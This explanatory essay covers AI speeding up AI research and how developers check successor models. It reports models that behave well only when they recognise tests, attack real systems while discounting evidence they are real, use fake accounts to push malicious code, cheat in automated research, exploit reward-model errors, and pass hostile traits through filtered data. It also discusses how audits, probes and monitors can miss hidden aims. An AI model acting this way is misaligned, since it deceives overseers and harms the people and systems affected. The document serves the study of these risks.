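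Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* why a doubling of overall progress implies a much larger change in the work of individual researchers. Progress comes partly from growth in computing power, which had not sped up, so algorithms must have improved two to three times as fast. Finding better algorithms takes both labour and computing power for experiments. If the rate of algorithmic progress is proportional to the square root of their product, tripling it with the same computing power takes nine times the labour. Cotra also allowed for the easiest ideas running out first and estimated a factor of roughly ten. Anthropic's staff informally reported a factor of about twelve.

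The acceleration may not extend to checking a successor's goals. Epoch AI found it mainly in programming and mathematics, where a computer can test whether an answer is right. No such test exists for whether a model's goals are good.

### A successor that people train

In the theory of seed AI, an AI edits its own code and decides for itself whether to accept the new version. Today developers train the successor, so nobody can read its goals in its code. The predecessor can still affect those goals by writing the training software, producing examples for the new model to learn from, or grading its answers. Any of these can introduce a fault, and existing proof tools can't rule one out in a large network.

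The lineage is also much shorter than the million rewrites Yudkowsky imagined. A company makes a few major models a year, so each check can take weeks and needn't be nearly as strict. But nobody knows the false acceptance rate of these checks. Confirming even a rate of 1 in 1,000 would take thousands of bad models, and researchers have only a few with known faults, most of them deliberately made that way.

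People decide whether to release each model, but a model can start helping to build its successor earlier, as soon as the company's own staff can use it. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that someone looking only at public models could argue that progress had not sped up, apart from one jump. The scores of unreleased models rule out that argument. The decision to allow internal use is therefore more important than the decision to release, and Anthropic now describes a review before internal use.

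The company can also change the rules for its own gate. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduces a list of complaints from the AI safety advocate Nathan Calvin. He says that Anthropic dropped its commitment to slow down or stop unilaterally if it could not give enough assurance about risk, and that a newer compliance framework contains nothing binding about internal use. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, defended both changes as necessary for flexibility.

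### What companies check, and what they can miss

The most common check is to run the model in many situations where it could lie, sabotage its task or exceed its instructions, and record what it does. Such tests can miss behaviour that is rare or appears only in circumstances nobody thought to try.

Checks can also miss behaviour that is already on record. On July 30, 2026, Anthropic disclosed three cases in which Claude had gained access to real computer systems during cybersecurity tests. The company had found them by searching about 141,000 transcripts. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that the search had overlooked some transcripts, which contained a fourth case, from January. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts and had Claude review the 9.2 million that looked relevant. It found nothing else as serious.

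A model that can recognise tests creates a different problem, because its good behaviour in them may not carry over to real use. Suppose a model misbehaves in 1% of the situations it takes to be real and never in those it recognises as tests. If it recognises 90% of the tests, a thousand tests will reveal about one case of misbehaviour instead of ten, and its developers will think it ten times safer than it is. Running more tests won't correct the estimate.

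In a test by Britain's AI Security Institute, Claude Mythos 5 used fake accounts to press a real software developer to approve malicious code. Newer models behaved better in later tests. *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (XenoSpectrum, 2026) reports that Anthropic and the institute disagree about whether this was because of better training or because the newer models detected that they were being tested. The later results show that the newer models are safer only if training was the reason, since a model that detects a test may behave differently outside it.

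Mistaking a real system for a simulation is also dangerous. In Anthropic's four incidents, the instructions told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected it to the real internet. The models discounted evidence that the systems were real and kept attacking them.

An audit for hidden aims checks whether a model's good behaviour is misleading. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks and colleagues (2025) tested such audits on a model they had trained to exploit errors in the system that scored its answers. One supposed error was a preference for recipes containing chocolate, so the model added chocolate even where it didn't belong. Four teams investigated the model without knowing what it had been trained to do, and three discovered the aim. The fourth could only talk to the model, and had no access to its internal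 numbers or training data.

The experiment shows that auditors can find an aim that a model doesn't admit to, and that they need good access to do so. It is weaker evidence of how often a real audit would succeed, because the researchers had planted the aim using documents that described it, and the teams could search those documents. An aim that arose by accident in training might leave no such evidence. Also, finding nothing in a real audit could mean either that the model is sound or that the auditors missed something.

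Inspecting a model's internal states could help with both problems, since it doesn't rely on the model being honest. One tool is a probe, a simple formula that looks for a particular pattern of activity in the network. *Simple Probes Can Catch Sleeper Agents* (MacDiarmid et al., 2024) describes probes built from pairs of statements, such as a yes and a no to a question about whether the model was doing something dangerous. The probes detected with high accuracy when models were about to misbehave, although they were built without any examples of that misbehaviour. The researchers cautioned that deliberately planted faults might be unusually easy to detect.

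Researchers can also change a model's internal states and observe how it behaves. Anthropic did this for the system card of Claude Sonnet 4.5, the report it published with the model in 2025. When researchers weakened patterns associated with recognising an artificial situation, the model misbehaved more in some tests. Its good behaviour therefore seems to have depended partly on recognising the tests, though interfering with a network can have other effects. In such experiments, researchers find only the patterns they know to look for. They also have to start again with a newly trained successor, because the same ideas may correspond to different patterns in it.

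### What passes from one model to the next

A predecessor can pass on traits through data that seem unrelated to them. In *Subliminal Learning*, Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025) told a language model that it loved owls and had it write thousands of lists of numbers. They removed any answer that was not simply a list of numbers, then trained a second copy of the original model on the rest. The second model named the owl as its favourite animal 12% of the time before this training and more than 60% of the time afterwards.

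Bad traits also passed from one model to another. In another experiment, the researchers started with a model that had become hostile after training on insecure code. They filtered its lists of numbers, and even removed numbers with unpleasant associations, such as 666. The model that learned from these lists still gave harmful answers to almost 10% of a set of ordinary questions, compared with less than 1% for models that learned from a normal model's lists.

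A short calculation shows why the subject of the data doesn't matter. Two copies of a network start with the same numbers, and training then changes the first copy, the teacher, by a small amount Δ. On any input, its outputs now differ from those of the second copy, the student, by about JΔ, where J is a table showing how much each output responds to each number. If the student takes one small training step to reduce the squared difference, its numbers change in the direction JᵀJΔ. To see how far this agrees with the teacher's change, multiply the two together:

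Δ · JᵀJΔ = |JΔ|² ≥ 0

The result can't be negative, so the step never moves the student away from the teacher's change and usually moves it some way towards that change. A student that learns to copy the teacher's lists of numbers therefore tends to pick up the teacher's other traits too.

The calculation assumes that both networks started with the same parameters, and the effect mostly disappeared when the researchers used two different kinds of model. The effect is therefore a serious concern when a company updates an existing model using text written by another version of it, but much less so when the company trains a successor from a new starting point. Where the effect occurs, developers who remove bad examples from the training data still need to know which model wrote the rest and whether that model was sound.

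Good traits could pass to a successor in the same way, but developers don't rely on that. They train each model to behave well, so they need to know how far the training carries over to new situations. Kutasov and colleagues (2026) studied this at Anthropic in *Teaching Claude Why*, using older Claude models. They trained a model to give people good advice about ethical dilemmas, then tested how it acted when it faced fictional dilemmas itself. Its misbehaviour on that test fell to about zero. Training on stories about AIs that behave well also helped, as did training on documents about Claude's constitution, which is Anthropic's statement of how Claude should act and why.

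Training on cases that closely resembled the test improved the model's score on that test but not on separate audits. So a company that fixed each fault by training on the test that exposed it could produce a successor that passed every known test but was no safer elsewhere.

Anthropic's interpretability team, which studies the inner workings of models, was less hopeful about alignment training in general in December 2026. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Jack Lindsey wrote that such training "often generalizes poorly". The team said that efforts to shape Claude's character often changed its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This is compatible with the work of Kutasov and colleagues, who show that some methods carry over much better than others, because the team was describing the usual result. A successor trained by a good method still needs testing in situations that its training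 did not cover.

The incidents of 2026 also show known faults persisting from one model to the next. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes the incidents partly to poor security and partly to two faults in the models, motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm for the sake of a narrow task. The company's checks had found both faults in earlier models, and it had described them in those models' system cards. Its training had not removed them, but the later models went into use anyway.

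### METR's review of a risk report

Because no single check is enough, Anthropic combines many kinds of evidence in a written argument that its models are safe enough to use. The first such argument, *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025), concluded that the risk of a model contributing to a catastrophe through its own misaligned actions was very low but not negligible. METR agreed, but it found that a later report, from February 2026, did not adequately support its conclusion about the risks of automated research (METR, 2026).

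The next report, Anthropic's *Risk Report* of August 2026, covers Claude Mythos 5 and an unreleased model called Model 2. Its case rests on several separate claims: that models are unlikely to have strong abilities that they can hide; that the faults Anthropic knows about are unlikely to do much harm; that models are very unlikely to have a severe, unnoticed fault that affects their behaviour generally; and that if a model does try to cause a catastrophe, other safeguards will probably limit the harm.

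The claim about unnoticed faults is the closest to what a seed AI's gate has to determine. Anthropic bases it on experience with its earlier models, experience with deliberately adversarial training, the particular methods used to train the new models, and the results of the alignment assessment. Experience with earlier models is useful evidence if a general fault would have shown up by now, but it would look just as reassuring if every model had the same fault and no check could detect it. Anthropic also admits in the report that models may recognise tests more often than it believes, and that their abilities or inclinations may change suddenly as they grow.

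In October, METR published its assessment of this part of the report, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). The reviewers agreed with Anthropic that the risk was probably low, but mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe. They gave less weight to the safeguards and the alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk if there were one.

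If a model is safe because its goals are good, its developers can hope to preserve those goals in a successor, but if it is safe because it is too weak to do much damage, each improvement removes some of the reason for trusting it. A gate could correctly approve every model in a series because each was too weak to do much damage, until it reached one that was strong enough to be dangerous, and nothing in its earlier record would warn the developers.

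Jurkovic and colleagues based their review only on Anthropic's internal version of the report and described their effort as relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have vetoed the review's publication or redacted any part of it but did neither, and the reviewers did not change their conclusions in response to its comments. But the internal version contained examples missing from the public one, and these convinced the reviewers that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

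A second METR review shows how much an assessment can depend on unpublished information. Anthropic's threshold for "dramatically accelerated" research is met when AI plausibly makes progress twice as fast as the best sustained rate before AI contributed much. The public report put the speedup below 2. According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), the private version expressed less certainty, and METR calculated 1.97 from one of its main indicators. In METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), the reviewers agree that the July models posed little risk of catastrophe but find it plausible that the company had already crossed its threshold. The uncertainty is as wide as 1.3 to 3, so the measurement can't establish whether the speedup had reached 2.

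Later reviewers should be able to see more. Akinai Kanehiro (2026) reported in Japan that in October Anthropic began giving six METR staff nearly the same access to its internal systems as its own risk team has, and that Anthropic can't veto what they publish about risk. More access makes it harder for a company to overlook or withhold bad evidence, but it doesn't provide a test for hidden aims where none exists.

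### Can AI do the checking?

If AI speeds up the building of models and people alone check them, the checks will fall behind. In June, Anthropic described human review of code as a bottleneck, and it now has Claude read every proposed change as well. When the company tested this automatic reviewer on old code, the reviewer would have caught only about a third of the bugs behind past failures of its website. A fault in a model's goals is harder to define than many bugs in code.

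AI has done well at safety research when it has a score to improve. In an experiment that Anthropic published in April 2026, agents looked for ways for a weak model to supervise a stronger one. Their score was how much they closed the gap between the weak model's performance alone and the strong model's performance after training on correct answers. Two people closed 23% of the gap in about a week. The agents closed 97%, using 800 combined hours of work and about $18,000 of computing. But people had chosen the problem and the scoring, and the method didn't transfer cleanly to full-size models.

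Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues (2026) extended this approach in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*. AI agents at Anthropic worked on ten measurable faults in small open models, including deception and flattery, and reduced all ten. The agents' best methods worked better than ideas from 28 experienced researchers.

The agents also tried to cheat 2.4% of the time, according to Four Signals' *Anthropic’s Claude fixed all 10 alignment failures* (2026). If each attempt at a problem independently carries that risk, there is a 91% chance that the agents will try to cheat at least once in a hundred attempts. People can cope with this if they can recognise cheating, for example by testing each method on data the agents have not seen. Cheating is a bigger problem when nobody knows what a correct result would look like.

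Judging safety research without a score is much harder for AI. *TASTE*, by Baig, Joren and Benton (2026), tests whether models can pick the better proposal for safety research in each of 92 pairs. The best model agreed with experts' choices 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing and the researchers' estimate of 77% for a person. With only 92 pairs, a result of 60% has a standard error of about five points, so even the best model's advantage over guessing is uncertain. When Sarah Wang repeated the test with newer models in November, they scored near chance, and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored below it. General progress in AI had evidently not improved models' judgement on this task.

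*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), METR's November study of what AI can contribute to AI research, found a similar weakness. One task was to design new evaluations of AI models. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR's staff found none of the results useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

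AI can do much of the searching, such as reading 9.2 million transcripts, and it can repair faults that people have learned to measure. The evidence doesn't support letting it decide what to measure or whether a safety argument is good enough. Anthropic's August report includes Claude's own review of the risk assessment, which could catch errors in the reasoning. The review is weak evidence about hidden aims, because a model with such aims would have a reason to approve the assessment. Using a different model only partly avoids this conflict of interest. If the reviewer comes from the same line of models, it may have the same blind spots, and agreement between the two would add little evidence.

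### A wait before the next model

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Amodei proposed a law to allow more time for the checks. Companies would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. He also wants compulsory risk assessments, outside testing, independent evaluators inside the companies and a government power to block risky training, but he opposes a general pause.

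The wait would come at the right point in the loop, before the new model could influence its successor. It would also slow progress less than stopping all development, since people and older models could keep working. Suppose a company works at 1.5 times its original speed with the old model's help and would work at twice its original speed with the new one's. During a 90-day wait, it would do work that would have taken 67.5 days with the new model, so it would lose about three weeks.

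Anthropic's search for incidents shows that a wait could be useful but isn't enough by itself. The case from January went unnoticed until August, far longer than 90 days. Once the company looked properly, it scanned 481 million transcripts within about six weeks. A wait would help if a thorough search were compulsory and had to start at once. It would do little about a hidden aim that the available tools can't detect, unless researchers used the time to build better tools.

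The law would also have to define "much stronger". A company could avoid the wait by releasing a series of slightly stronger models that together made the same progress. Measuring each model against the last one to go through a full wait would prevent this, but METR had difficulty deciding whether the speedup had reached 2, which suggests that companies and regulators would argue about the measurements.

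David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", meaning that established companies would shape the rules to protect themselves. The worry is reasonable for expensive assessments, which large companies can afford more easily than small ones. It applies less to the wait, which would delay the companies with the strongest models and give the others time to catch up.

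Letting other developers catch up is a risk if they are less careful. In June, Anthropic argued that slowing development would probably be good if everyone did it, but could leave the world less safe if it only helped the least cautious developers. A national law would not bind companies abroad, and training runs are easy to hide. People who expect very rapid progress may instead think 90 days is far too short. After METR's assessment, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) forecast in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI would probably be able to replace all of a company's human researchers at some point in 2027, unless developers deliberately slowed down.

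Faster progress would also increase the time lost by waiting. If a new model could make development ten times as fast as the old one, the company would spend 90 days on work that the new model could help it finish in nine. The time lost would rise from about three weeks to 81 days, and a company would have the most to gain from skipping the check when its new model could change its successor the most.
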